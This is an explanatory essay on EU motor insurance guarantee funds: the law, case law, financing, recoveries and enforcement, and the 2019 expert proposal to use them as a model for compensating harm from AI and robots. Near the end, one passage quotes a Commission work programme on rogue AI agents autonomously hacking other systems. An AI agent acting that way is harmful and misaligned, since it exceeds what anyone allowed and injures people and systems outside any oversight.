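# EU motor insurance guarantee funds as a model for compensating victims of AI

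## How EU law guarantees payment to victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles

A motor insurance guarantee fund is a national body that compensates people for harm from uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Article 10 of the Motor Insurance Directive (*Directive 2009/103/EC*, 2009) requires every Member State of the European Union (EU) to have one. The funds are part of a larger system in which vehicles must be insured and insurers pay the people those vehicles injure. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission suggested the funds as a possible model for compensating harm from AI and other new digital technologies.

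Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian and drives off, and nobody notes the number plate. The pedestrian has a broken pelvis and cannot work for months. National law will normally require someone, usually the driver or the keeper of the car, to compensate her. This legal duty to compensate another person for harm is called civil liability. Sometimes this liability depends on fault, so she would have to show that the driver did something wrong, such as speeding. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that the car injured her.

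A right to compensation is worth little if the person responsible has no money, and few drivers could pay for years of medical care. The law therefore makes liability insurance compulsory so that victims can be paid. Article 18 of the Directive lets victims claim directly from the insurer of the person responsible. Whoever pays the victim may then have a right to recover the money from the person responsible, known as recourse.

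None of this helps the pedestrian while the driver is unknown. She may well have a good legal claim, but she has nobody to bring it against and no insurer to contact. If the police find the driver and he is uninsured, he probably cannot pay. The guarantee fund exists to compensate victims in both cases.

### From border checks to guarantee funds

EU motor insurance law began as a way to support free movement. European states used to check at their frontiers whether incoming cars had insurance, because national requirements differed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Gábor Csonka and Others v Magyar Állam* (2013), the legislature adopted the First Directive in 1972 because those differences could impede the movement of vehicles and people. States could stop checking only if they could assume that every car was insured, so the First Directive made insurance compulsory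 throughout the Community.

Compulsory insurance alone did not guarantee payment to victims of drivers who were uninsured or who fled. Some countries had made arrangements for these victims long before EU law required them. The English High Court's *Colley v Shuker & Ors* (2020) traces the British fund, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, to a 1946 agreement with the government. The Second Directive, which the Council adopted on 30 December 1983 and published in 1984, required every Member State to have such arrangements. Further directives followed in 1990, 2000 and 2005, and in 2009 the EU legislature merged these four and the First Directive into the present one.

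The Commission evaluated the system in 2017 and concluded that it worked well on the whole, but found some weak points, including the position of victims when an insurer goes bankrupt. *Directive (EU) 2021/2118 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) amended the rules in response.

### The duty to insure and the minimum cover

Article 3 requires each Member State to ensure that insurance covers civil liability for the use of vehicles normally based on its territory, including liability for personal injury and property damage. Since the 2021 amendment, "vehicle" has meant any land vehicle, other than one on rails, that runs on mechanical power alone and has a maximum design speed above 25 km/h, or above 14 km/h if it weighs more than 25 kg. This excludes bicycles with an electric motor that only assists the rider. "Use" means any use as a means of transport, on any terrain, whether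 the vehicle is moving or stationary.

Article 9 sets the minimum cover that states must require, though they may require more. For personal injury, the minimum is either EUR 6.45 million per accident, however many people are hurt, or EUR 1.3 million per injured party. For property damage, it is EUR 1.3 million per accident. The previous minimums, listed in the European Commission's *The adaptation in line with inflation of minimum amounts of cover* (2016), were EUR 6.07 million per claim and EUR 1.22 million per victim for personal injury, and EUR 1.22 million for property damage.

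The Commission must review the amounts against consumer prices every five years, starting from 22 December 2021. The first period ends on 22 December 2026, and the Commission then has six months to adopt new figures. The 2021 amounts therefore still apply in early December 2026.

### What the fund must do for the victim

Article 10 requires the fund to compensate personal injury and property damage caused by an unidentified or uninsured vehicle, at least up to the limits of the insurance obligation. A hit-and-run victim is therefore guaranteed the same minimum cover for injuries as someone hit by an insured car.

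The victim can apply directly to the fund. The fund may ask her for information and must give her a reasoned reply about payment based on what she provides. Article 10 sets no deadline for the reply, and national rules govern how the fund pays.

Member States may make the fund's payment subsidiary, so that other bodies with a duty to compensate the victim, such as social security, pay their share first. They may not let the fund require the victim to prove in any way that the person liable cannot pay or refuses to. Without this ban, the victim of a known but uninsured driver might have to sue the driver, win, and enforce the judgment before the fund paid anything. The EU legislature explained in the Directive's introductory recitals that the fund is better placed than the victim to bring an action against the party liable. The ban therefore moves the lawsuit, and the risk that the driver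 has no money, from the victim to a fund that can bear them.

Article 11 addresses delays caused by disputes between an insurer and the fund over which must pay. For example, the insurer may say that a policy lapsed the day before the accident, while the fund says it was still in force. National law must designate one of them to pay the victim without delay. If it later emerges that the other should have paid, that party must reimburse the one that did.

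### Claims that the fund may refuse

A state may exclude passengers from compensation if they voluntarily got into a car they knew was uninsured, but the fund must prove that they knew. The exclusion does not apply to pedestrians, who have no comparable choice about the vehicle that hits them.

States may also limit or exclude compensation for property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle. The stated reason is the risk of fraud. An owner who has scraped a car against a gatepost could blame a vehicle that never existed, and the fund would have no other driver to question.

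The exclusion does not apply where the fund has paid for significant personal injuries to anyone hurt in the same accident. A serious injury is much harder to fake than a dented door, so it makes the claim that another vehicle was involved more credible. Each state defines "significant" in its national law and may take into account whether the injury needed hospital care. The state can still require the victim to bear up to EUR 500 of the property damage, an amount known as an excess.

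### Stolen and exempt vehicles

A stolen car is usually insured, but under a policy the thief did not buy. Article 13 voids certain exclusion clauses against injured third parties, including those that exclude drivers who lack a licence or the owner's permission. The insurer of a stolen car therefore generally pays the people the thief injures. A state may instead assign these cases to its guarantee fund. If it does, it may set an excess of up to EUR 250 for property damage.

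Passengers who knew that the car was stolen can lose their protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Affaire C-370/24 Nastolo* (2025) concerned a woman who accepted a lift in a stolen car in the Italian town of Lodi in 2016 and was seriously injured in a crash. She claimed EUR 233,076 from the company handling the case for the Italian fund. Italian case law required her to prove that she had not known of the theft, which matters in practice because ignorance is nearly impossible to prove. The Court held that the fund must instead prove that she had known. It read the exception narrowly, as one for victims who had themselves created the situation.

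Some vehicles are lawfully uninsured. Article 5 allows a state to exempt listed persons, public or private, if it designates a body to compensate their victims. It also allows a state to exempt certain types of vehicle, vehicles formally withdrawn from use, those used only in areas with restricted access, such as parts of ports and airports, and those not admitted to public roads. The state must treat vehicles in these categories like illegally uninsured ones, so their victims can turn to the guarantee fund. If the accident happens abroad, the fund there has a claim against the fund in the vehicle's home country.

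The Directive leaves one gap in this protection. If a member state exempts vehicles not admitted to public roads from compulsory insurance, it may also release its guarantee fund from paying for damage they cause in places closed to the public. A person injured there may have no insurer or fund to claim from under the Directive.

### When there is a policy but no payment

The scope of the fund follows the scope of the duty to insure. *Opinion of Advocate General Medina delivered on 16 July 2026* describes Articles 3 and 10 of the Directive as covering the same type of events, with the fund as a last resort. An advocate general gives the Court of Justice non-binding advice before it rules. The case came from Spain, where an uninsured driver deliberately ran over and killed a man outside a nightclub. Medina advised that the Directive covers accidents and not deliberate killing, so EU law does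 not oblige the fund to pay, though Spain may still require it to.

Article 10 covers unidentified vehicles and vehicles for which the duty of insurance under Article 3 "has not been satisfied". Whether the second group includes a car with a policy that fails to pay has been disputed since the Second Directive was drafted. The Commission originally proposed that a vehicle should count as uninsured whenever the insurer could lawfully refuse to pay, but the Council left that provision out. In an earlier case, Advocate General Lenz concluded that the legislature had not conceived the fund as a general "catch-all", but he also wrote that the fund would have to pay if the victim had no claim against the insurer "for whatever reason". The High Court quoted his opinion at length in *Colley*, where each side relied on the part that supported its case.

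In *Csonka*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU rules did not require guarantee funds to pay when a driver's insurer was insolvent. Five Hungarian drivers had bought compulsory insurance and caused damage, but had to pay their victims themselves because their insurer was insolvent. They sued the Hungarian state, arguing that it had failed to put the EU rules on guarantee funds properly into national law. The Court held that the duty to insure is unmet only where no policy exists for the vehicle. Payment from the fund is justified in that case because an uninsured car on the road shows that the insurance system the state had to set up has failed. Member States had to ensure that drivers bought insurance, but did not have to guarantee that insurers would stay solvent. These drivers had met the duty to insure by taking out policies, and their insurer's later insolvency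 did not change this.

The English Court of Appeal also read the duty generously in *Lewis v Tindale*, which the High Court discussed in *Colley*. A car had injured a man on private land, where EU law required insurance but British law did not. The Court of Appeal held that the Motor Insurers' Bureau had to compensate him, even though the government was at fault for not making insurance compulsory there. This is compatible with *Csonka*, since no policy covered the accident.

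Before the 2021 amendment, victims of uninsured drivers had a guaranteed payer, but it was hard to defend that someone hit by a driver who had obeyed the law and bought insurance might have none if the insurer became insolvent. Some countries had closed this gap themselves. According to Chambers and Partners' *The Motor Insurance Directive and Compensation Funds*, Malta's fund already paid Maltese residents when an insurer licensed in Malta became insolvent. The amendment added Article 10a, which extended such protection across the EU.

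Each state must now have a body, new or existing, that compensates victims who live there if the vehicle's insurer enters bankruptcy or winding-up proceedings. Victims apply to the body in their home state, even if the insurer was based in another. Within three months of the claim, the body must make a reasoned offer or, if it is not liable or the claim is still in dispute, give a reasoned reply. It must pay within three months of the victim accepting an offer.

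The body that has paid can then claim full reimbursement from its counterpart in the insurer's home country. The counterpart has up to six months to pay, unless the two bodies have agreed otherwise in writing. The country that authorised the insurer thus bears the cost of its failure, and may raise contributions only from insurers it has authorised. Article 10a also addresses the complaint of the drivers in *Csonka* by barring the body that pays from recovering money from a policyholder for liability that the insolvent insurer would have covered.

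### Why the victim still needs a claim in national law

These rules determine who pays the victim, but national law largely determines whether anyone owes compensation and how much. Article 1(2) defines an injured party as a person "entitled to compensation" for loss or injury caused by vehicles, which presupposes that the entitlement comes from another rule. Article 12(3) extends compulsory insurance to pedestrians and cyclists who have a right to compensation under national civil law, without affecting civil liability or the amount of damages. Medina likewise summarised the settled case law as holding that EU law defines and guarantees the duty to insure, while national law essentially governs the extent of compensation.

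The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the definition of an injured party strictly in a Polish case, which it summarised in its press release *Motor vehicle liability insurance* (2026). Car owners who thought insurers had paid them too little had sold the rest of their claims to debt recovery companies. The Court held that these companies were not injured parties because their rights came from a contract, not from national civil liability law.

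German law explicitly ties claims against its guarantee fund to liability. *Insolvency*, a page by Verkehrsopferhilfe, the German fund, reproduces the statute, under which a person with a compensation claim against the vehicle's keeper, owner or driver may also assert it against the fund. The fund replaces a missing payer but does not create a claim where national law gives none.

This is a problem for hit-and-run victims, who may be unable to prove that the missing driver was speeding or looking at his phone. If national law requires fault, a pedestrian's claim can fail for lack of evidence, and the fund then owes her nothing. Under strict liability, she only has to prove that a vehicle hit her. The Directive requires both kinds of country to have a fund but does not remove this difference between them.

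Suppose she spends nine days in hospital, and her country treats a stay of that length as a sign of significant injury. The fund then cannot refuse her property claim on the ground that the vehicle is unidentified. Suppose also that national law makes the keeper of the car strictly liable, but reduces her compensation by a fifth because she crossed against a red light.

| | Personal injury | Property |
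|---|---:|---:|
| Loss | EUR 180,000 | EUR 1,800 |
| After the reduction of one fifth | EUR 144,000 | EUR 1,440 |
| After the excess of EUR 500 | EUR 144,000 | EUR 940 |

The fund pays her EUR 144,940. If her injuries had been far worse and her compensation after the reduction had been EUR 1.6 million, the payment would depend on which minimum her country had chosen under Article 9. If it had chosen EUR 1.3 million per injured party, a fund that paid only the minimum would leave her EUR 300,000 short. If it had chosen EUR 6.45 million per accident, and she was the only person hurt, the fund would cover the whole sum.

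A year later the police find the car. If it was insured, the insurer reimburses the fund under the national rules, and the pedestrian can ask the insurer for the missing EUR 500, because Article 17 forbids insurers to make injured parties bear an excess. If it was uninsured, she keeps her compensation and the fund tries to recover the EUR 144,940 from those responsible. If they cannot pay, the loss falls on the fund, and therefore on the insurers and policyholders whose levies usually finance it.

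## How the funds are financed and how they limit uninsured driving

Insured drivers in France pay a 1.2% levy on their motor liability premiums to finance the national guarantee fund, the Fonds de garantie des assurances obligatoires de dommages (FGAO), a private-law body that dates from 1951. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des finances, de l'économie générale et du contrôle budgétaire* (2025) records the June 2025 testimony of the fund's director general, Julien Rencki, to members of parliament about its finances. In 2024 the fund compensated about 8,000 people for bodily injury, including the relatives of 168 people who had died.

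The fund paid about EUR 123 million to victims of uninsured accidents that year. *Soutenabilité financière et transparence dispositif d'indemnisation des victimes*, a written question from June 2026 by the member of parliament Sophie Blanc, puts the FGAO's recoveries at EUR 12.1 million. The levy has to cover most of the difference.

At the time of the testimony, the FGAO's obligations exceeded its assets by about EUR 100 million. It had not run out of cash and held investments of about EUR 3 billion, but that money has to pay for accidents that have already happened, and some of the injured will receive annuities for decades.

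The numbers of road accidents and victims have been falling, but each serious injury costs more. Rencki attributed this to longer lives, the cost of care and court decisions that favour fuller compensation. He wanted the government to reduce uninsured driving, which he considered a better way to balance the accounts than a higher levy.

### How the levy follows the cost

The German fund, Verkehrsopferhilfe, divides its costs among insurers each year instead of charging a fixed rate. Its current statutes, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bekanntmachung über den Entschädigungsfonds für Schäden aus Fahrzeugunfällen* (2025), base each insurer's contribution on its share of German motor liability premiums in the year before last. An insurer that leaves the market must still contribute to the cost of accidents that happened while it was there. A costly year therefore raises insurers' bills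 in Germany, while in France it adds to the fund's deficit until the rate rises or costs fall.

Verkehrsopferhilfe finances its protection against insurer insolvency separately. Insurers authorised in Germany contribute according to their premiums there and in the rest of the European Economic Area. The fund keeps a reserve of up to EUR 1 million for this purpose and collects more when an insurer fails or seems likely to. It can require insurers to pay within two weeks.

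Austrian law describes the basic calculation in words. Under the provision reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 14 VOEG Finanzierung der Entschädigungsleistungen*, insurers reimburse the compensation paid and reasonable administrative costs, minus any money recovered, in proportion to their premium income. As a formula:

levy rate = (compensation + running costs − recoveries) / premiums collected

Suppose a country has 10 million insured vehicles and 100,000 uninsured ones, and the average liability premium is EUR 300. Then the owners of another 100,000 vehicles stop paying for insurance. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that twice as many uninsured vehicles cause twice as much harm.

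| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uninsured vehicles | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Compensation | EUR 36 million | EUR 72 million |
| Running costs | EUR 4 million | EUR 6 million |
| Recoveries | EUR 4 million | EUR 8 million |
| Premiums collected | EUR 3,000 million | EUR 2,970 million |
| Levy rate needed | 1.20% | 2.36% |
| Levy on a premium of EUR 300 | EUR 3.60 | EUR 7.07 |

The levy rate almost doubles, nearly all because compensation rises. Losing 100,000 premiums has little effect because almost 10 million remain. If the rate stayed at 1.2%, the levy would raise EUR 35.6 million against a net cost of EUR 70 million, leaving the fund EUR 34.4 million short every year.

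By making insurance more expensive, the levy could lead some people to drop their insurance, which would raise the levy again. The effect would probably be small in this example, where the extra cost is EUR 3.47 a year, but it could matter more in a country where a large share of drivers had no insurance.

The Motor Insurers' Bureau, the British fund, is an example from outside the EU. Its *Business Plan 2026* sets that year's levy at GBP 533.1 million. The bureau expects to pay GBP 456.3 million in claims and recover GBP 18 million. Most of the rest goes to running costs, future regular payments to injured people, and measures against uninsured driving.

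A levy based on premiums partly reflects risk, since insurers charge more for drivers and vehicles they expect to cost more. Switzerland, also outside the EU, varies the contribution directly by type of vehicle. According to the 2025 annual report of NVB und NGF, the Swiss insurance bureau and guarantee fund, the contribution for heavy vehicles rose because of the cost of the accidents they cause.

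### Whom the fund pursues

Germany's *Gesetz über die Pflichtversicherung für Kraftfahrzeughalter* (1965) lets the fund reclaim its costs from the people whose liability it has covered, such as the driver, keeper or owner. The victim's claims against them, and against any insurer that should have paid, also pass to the fund. After a hit-and-run, the fund has nobody to pursue unless the driver is found.

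Even identified drivers often cannot pay. In 2024 the FGAO recovered an amount equal to about 10% of what it paid out, although some of the money related to accidents from earlier years. Rencki told the Assemblée nationale that the average debtor's ability to pay was very low. The fund reaches an agreement in 90% of cases and goes to court in the rest. It cannot issue enforceable payment orders itself, but the 2025 budget law gave it access to the national register of bank accounts, which should make hidden money easier to find.

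Recoveries are low elsewhere too. In Cyprus they rose from 7.2% of payments in 2023 to 11.8% in 2025, according to Politis' *Uninsured Vehicles Cost €19.2m in Compensation Since 2021*. The British figures work out at about 4%, but MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* shows that hit-and-runs accounted for almost two thirds of new claims in 2024. Portugal's fund did better, recovering EUR 2.97 million in 2025, equal to about 25% of the EUR 11.99 million it paid out that year, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2026).

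Portuguese law lets the fund claim from someone who had a duty to insure the vehicle and failed to, even if that person is not liable for the accident. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this rule in its *Judgment in Case C-80/17* (2018), known as *Juliana*. Having an additional person to pursue may help the fund recover money, though the published totals do not show how much.

Alina Juliana had stopped driving because of health problems and left her car in her yard, still registered and in working order but uninsured. In November 2006 her son took the car without her knowledge and went off the road. He and his two passengers died. The fund compensated those entitled to claim through the passengers, then sued Mrs Juliana for EUR 437,345.85. She replied that she was not liable for the accident and had no duty to insure a car she did not intend to use.

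The Court held that the car needed insurance as long as it was registered and capable of being driven, whatever its owner intended. It also held that EU law allows the fund to seek recourse against an owner in her position. The rules mention recourse against the person responsible for the accident but let each state decide who else the fund may pursue. States may therefore adopt the Portuguese rule but do not have to.

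In *Fundo de Garantia Automóvel contre Alina Antónia Destapado Pão Mole Juliana* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument by Germany, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom that the duty to insure did not need to cover the parked car because the fund could compensate the victims anyway. The Court reasoned that the fund's obligation to pay depends on the duty to insure. If that duty had not covered the car, EU law would not have required the fund to pay the passengers' families.

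When no driver is to blame, it is harder for a fund to identify who should reimburse it. MIB is asking for a right to recover its costs from manufacturers when a vehicle fault causes a crash. Otherwise, it argues, motorists who pay their premiums would bear the cost of technology failures.

### Plates, registers and penalties

Because funds recover so little through recourse, their finances depend mainly on the number of uninsured vehicles. These vehicles are fairly easy to find because each number plate identifies a registered vehicle. The authorities can therefore compare the vehicle register with insurers' records without waiting for an accident.

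France has had a register of insured vehicles since 2019, and it now covers 57 million. Police can check a plate against it automatically and fine the driver a fixed EUR 750 if the vehicle is not listed. Rencki wanted the government to automate these checks further. The interior ministry estimates that 650,000 vehicles are uninsured, or about 1% of the total.

In Germany the share is about 0.1%, according to Rencki, who pointed out that German owners need insurance before they can register a vehicle. German law also provides for insurers to notify the registration authority when their cover ends. It requires motor insurers to accept applicants, with few exceptions, so drivers whom insurers would rather avoid can still get the required insurance.

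Ireland penalises people only if they drive uninsured, so the police have to catch them on the road. The Irish fund wants "continuous vehicle coverage", under which an owner must keep a vehicle insured unless it is formally off the road. The Irish Examiner's *One in 15 vehicles on Irish roads uninsured or unregistered in 2025* (2026) reports the fund's claims that 25 European countries use such a system and that the uninsured share in Britain fell from about 6% to 2.5% after Britain introduced one. This comparison does not separate the effect of the new system from that of other measures, such as police seizures.

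Many uninsured drivers respond to a reminder. In 2024 British enforcement programmes sent 961,844 letters to people they suspected of being uninsured, and 627,053 of them acted to correct their insurance status. Police also made more than 45,000 enquiries to MIB's helpline and seized the vehicle in about a third of those cases.

### What the national figures measure

Some countries publish the number of claims to their fund, and others estimate the number of uninsured vehicles. These two figures can move in different directions.

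| Country | What is counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | New claims to the fund | 4,873 in 2025, up 9% on 2024 |
| Cyprus | Claims to the fund | 1,083 in 2021, 1,725 in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Claims involving uninsured drivers | 25,000 in 2004, about 9,000 a year now |
| Ireland | Vehicles uninsured or missing from the fleet database | 211,371 at the end of 2025, about 6.5% |
| France | Estimated uninsured vehicles | 650,000, about 1% |

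The Portuguese fund paid 4% less in 2025 despite receiving more claims. About 87% of the new claims concerned property damage, and payments for deaths fell by more than half. So a small fund's costs can depend more on a few serious accidents than on the total number of claims. The Portuguese regulator attributed the growth in claims to heavier traffic since the pandemic and to persistent uninsured driving.

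In Cyprus, claims rose by 59% in four years, but payments in 2025 were below their 2023 peak. The head of the insurers' association told Politis that better enforcement, population growth and more vehicles might each explain part of the increase in detected uninsured vehicles.

Only about half of the Irish figure consists of private vehicles known to be uninsured. The other 105,942 are commercial and other "non-private" vehicles that are either uninsured or absent from the database, so some of them may well be insured. The British decline is large, but MIB acknowledges that progress has stalled in recent years.

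Police figures can be misleading too. In France, the number of recorded offences for driving uninsured doubled in five years while fewer victims came to the fund. Rencki attributed the rise in offences to the police getting better at catching offenders. This is plausible, since France introduced the automatic register and a faster procedure for fines during this period.

### Does the fund weaken the incentive to insure?

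Insured drivers subsidise uninsured ones, because they pay the levy and the fund recovers only a small part of its costs from the uninsured drivers. The amount per driver is modest under the French levy (EUR 3.60 on a liability premium of EUR 300), but that doesn't make it fair. The argument for accepting the subsidy is that the injured person would otherwise usually bear the loss.

It is less clear that the fund encourages people to drive uninsured. It pays the victim, but the driver still owes the money. Without the fund, the driver would owe the same amount to the victim, who might not have the money or energy to sue. Funds routinely pursue these debts, so a driver with a house or savings may have more to fear from a fund than from the victim. In France the debt can reach millions of euros.

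Recourse does little to deter people who own almost nothing, and they account for much of uninsured driving. Rencki described the typical uninsured driver in France as a man, often under 30, with little or no income. These drivers would have had little to fear from a victim's lawsuit either, so the fund removes little deterrence.

Fines have to make up for this, but some are too low because they are less than the premium a driver avoids. The British penalty is GBP 300, and MIB wants to raise it to GBP 1,200, which it says is about double the average premium. That puts the average premium at around GBP 600, so a driver would have to be fined twice a year for the current fines to match it. In Cyprus the fixed penalty is EUR 200, while some young motorcyclists pay more than EUR 500 for insurance. Cypriot courts can impose much heavier sentences, and British police can seize the car, so the deterrent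 is stronger than the fines alone.

Not everyone makes this calculation. Some people misunderstand what the law requires, and others let a policy lapse by mistake, which is presumably why so many act when they receive a letter.

These statistics cannot show how many people would buy insurance if there were no fund, since every member state has one. Some drivers may also feel less guilty about going uninsured because they know a victim would be paid, and claims data cannot measure that. However, the uninsured share is about ten times as high in France as in Germany, and both countries have funds. The existence of a fund therefore cannot explain the difference, but Germany's insurance check before registration might.

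The government may have a weaker incentive to limit uninsured driving. It controls registration, police checks and fines, but insured drivers pay most of the cost when these fail. A government that had to cover the FGAO's deficit from its own budget might be quicker to automate the checks that Rencki asked for.

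## What the 2019 expert report proposed and what EU law adopted

The suggestion to use Article 10 as a model comes near the end of *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The European Commission set up the group, but the report gives the views of its independent members, not the Commission's. Sixteen experts, most of them legal scholars, wrote the report as the group's New Technologies Formation.

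The 2019 expert report concluded that existing national laws gave victims of new technologies at least basic protection. However, some systems are so complex and opaque, or change so much in use, that their victims might receive less compensation than people hurt in a similar way by a person or a conventional machine. The experts wanted to remove that difference. They first set out who should be liable and how victims could prove their claims, and discussed insurance and funds only at the end.

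### Who should be liable

The expert group recommended strict liability for technologies that operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. In 2019 this mainly meant machines that move in public, such as self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. In one of the report's examples, a sensor failure causes a factory's transport robot to leave the building and run into a passer-by. Under the recommendation, the passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving that anyone there was at fault.

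Smart home appliances would usually fall outside this rule. So would stationary surgical and industrial robots, because patients and factory workers already have other protection. This boundary is debatable, since a faulty heating controller can burn down a block of flats without moving, and diagnostic software can miss a tumour. The experts relied on other rules for such cases. For example, they thought a hospital should be liable for a malfunctioning surgical robot as it would be for a human assistant.

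Strict liability would fall on the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of the technology and benefits from its use. A self-driving car may have two operators. The owner decides when and where to travel, while a company continuously updates the software and maps. The experts proposed that the one with more control over the risk be liable, and they advised lawmakers to specify in advance who that is. For example, the law could name the provider that enters the car in the national register, and that provider would also take out the insurance.

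### Logs as evidence

Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove that the technology caused the harm. The expert group therefore wanted producers to build in logging where the records are typically essential for finding out what happened and the cost is proportionate. This would require logs in self-driving cars but not in a talking doll, because the doll's logs would include children's conversations.

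If the log is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the victim needed the log to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption. Suppose two self-driving cars, which normally exchange signals about which goes first, collide while changing lanes. The owner of one refuses to hand over her car's data. The court would presume that her car signalled the other to go first and then went anyway. If the data were missing because the producer had not built in logging, the owner would have to compensate the victim but could recover the money from the producer.

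The presumption helps only victims who know whom to sue. A pedestrian knocked down by an unidentified delivery robot that drives on does not know whom to ask for its log.

### Insurance where it is needed and obtainable

According to the expert group, compulsory liability insurance is more justified when the possible harm is more frequent or severe, and when the operator is less likely to be able to pay for it. The experts warned lawmakers not to require insurance for every activity subject to strict liability. A large company may be able to pay from its own funds. Insurers may also refuse to cover a new technology because they have too little experience to price the risk, and requiring insurance would then effectively ban the technology.

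The experts suggested that lawmakers could soften this problem by capping liability or by accepting other financial security in place of an insurance policy. They cited motor traffic as evidence that compulsory insurance can work well, and thought that victims of comparable risks should perhaps be able to claim directly from the insurer, as road accident victims can.

### What the passage on funds recommends

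The expert group saw no need for new kinds of compensation funds if its liability rules functioned properly. It recommended only that, where the law makes liability insurance compulsory, a fund should also pay for damage caused by "an unidentified or uninsured technology". The group said Article 10 of the Motor Insurance Directive "may serve as a model".

The fund therefore exists only where insurance is compulsory. If a country requires insurance for delivery robots, a pedestrian hit by an uninsured one can claim from the fund. But if the maker of a medical app had no duty to insure and has gone bankrupt, a patient harmed by the app has no such fund to claim from, even if her legal case is excellent.

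Finding 34 summarises the passage in broader terms. It allows funds for victims who are entitled to compensation "but whose claims cannot be satisfied", which also describes the patient. The experts did not explain the difference. The passage is more specific and probably the better guide to what they meant, but someone who wanted a wider fund could fairly quote the finding.

The report covers insurance and funds in little more than two of its roughly sixty pages. Its plan is weakest where no insurer will offer cover. Under the plan, lawmakers should not require insurance there, so there would be no fund either, and victims would depend on the operator's own money. A no-fault scheme financed by taxes or industry contributions could pay them without waiting for an insurance market to develop. It could also help people with small claims, whose lawsuits may cost more than they recover.

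The 2019 expert report notes that a cap on liability can make a risk insurable, and it mentions a partnership between the state and private insurers for catastrophic losses, as the United States has for nuclear power plants. The experts also wanted losses to fall on those who control a risk or can avoid it at the lowest cost, and a tax-funded scheme would weaken the link between controlling a risk and paying for the harm. But a cap can leave badly injured people without full compensation, and a start-up that no insurer will cover may struggle to get a bank guarantee.

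### The wider funds Parliament had considered

Two years earlier, the European Parliament (2017) had adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It considered compulsory insurance for robots, supplemented by a fund for damage that no insurance covered, as with cars. In paragraph 59 it also asked the Commission to examine several more ambitious designs:

- a fund that would do more than fill gaps in insurance
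- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contribute to a fund or jointly take out insurance
- one general fund for all smart autonomous robots, or a separate fund for each category
- a one-off fee when a robot enters the market, or regular payments during its lifetime
- an EU register linking each robot to its fund through an individual number

Limited liability would have changed the purpose of the fund. After a motor guarantee fund compensates a victim, the uninsured driver owes the fund the full amount. Suppose a robot causes EUR 5 million of harm and its manufacturer has limited its liability to EUR 1 million by contributing to a fund. Either the fund pays the other EUR 4 million and cannot recover it from the manufacturer, or the victims do not receive it.

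The expert group mentioned these ideas only in a footnote. It cited paragraph 59(b) to support its own proposal, although that paragraph concerns a fund with additional purposes. Paragraph 58, on gaps in insurance, matches the proposal better. The experts saw no need for the most controversial item in paragraph 59, a legal status for robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a robot had no assets, its victims would gain nothing by suing it.

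### Hacking as a violent crime

The expert group made a separate proposal for victims of hacking, who often cannot identify the person responsible. It suggested treating people seriously injured through cybercrime like victims of violent crime, for whom a 2004 EU directive already requires national compensation schemes. This no-fault scheme would cover only cybercrimes equivalent to violent offences. Someone seriously injured when a hacker sabotaged her insulin pump might qualify, but someone who had lost her savings or family photos would not.

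France has a fund of this kind, the FGTI, which compensates victims of terrorism and other crimes. At the end of 2024 it had obligations of about EUR 9 billion and assets of about EUR 3 billion, a far larger gap than that of the FGAO, the French motor fund. Like the FGAO, the FGTI can keep paying for now because many of its obligations fall due years ahead. But closing the gap of EUR 6 billion would take more than 900 million payments of its levy, a flat EUR 6.50 on each property insurance contract.

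Serious injuries from hacking may be rare enough for such a fund to cover. The danger is a single attack that injures many people at once, for example by disabling the brakes of thousands of cars. A flat levy also does nothing to encourage better security, because a software company with careless security pays the same per contract as a household.

Motor insurance law offers another solution, which the experts did not discuss. A hacked delivery robot resembles a stolen car, whose insurer generally has to pay the victims. If a hacked robot's insurer also had to pay, victims would not need to find the hacker or prove a crime, and they could claim for damaged property as well as injuries. The insurer could charge more for robots with poor security.

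The experts may have had good reasons for proposing a separate scheme. The stolen-car rule requires an insurance policy, and most hackable devices have none. Motor liability insurance mainly protects people other than the driver, while the report's passage on hacking is about "users of software-based technologies", who may be hurt by their own devices. A hacker may also take over a whole fleet and leave one insurer with thousands of claims, while a car theft normally involves one car. These points justify a separate scheme for a hacked insulin pump but are less convincing for a delivery robot that must be insured anyway.

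A further difficulty since 2019 is that a scheme for crime victims may not apply if an AI agent attacks without anyone telling it to. Criminal law usually requires a person who intended the offence, so there may be no crime. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among recent threats.

### Parliament's plan for compulsory insurance

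The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2020. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, it asked the Commission to propose a regulation and attached a full draft. Operators of high-risk AI systems, listed in an annex, would be strictly liable and would have to hold liability insurance. Parliament referred to the Motor Insurance Directive as a precedent. For other systems, the law would presume the operator was at fault unless they proved otherwise.

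The draft would also have required the operator to compensate the victim if a third party, such as a hacker, had interfered with one of these other systems and was untraceable or unable to pay. The stolen-car rule similarly puts the risk on the owner's insurer, but the draft did not require operators of these other systems to insure, so the victim would have depended on the operator's own money or voluntary insurance.

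Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation mechanism for filling gaps in insurance and preferred that the Commission work with insurers on better data and new products. But the draft encouraged member states to set up temporary special funds in exceptional cases, such as an event with many victims whose losses far exceeded the liability caps. These funds could also cover harm from a dangerous system that was not yet on the high-risk list and so had no compulsory insurance.

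The caps make the first of these cases quite likely. For death and personal injury, the operator would pay at most EUR 2 million for a single operation of the system, shared among all the victims. If a high-risk machine injured ten people with losses of EUR 500,000 each, they would receive EUR 200,000 each. The victims or a special fund would have to bear the remaining EUR 3 million. A motor policy with the current minimum cover of EUR 6.45 million per accident would compensate all ten in full.

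### The AI Liability Directive

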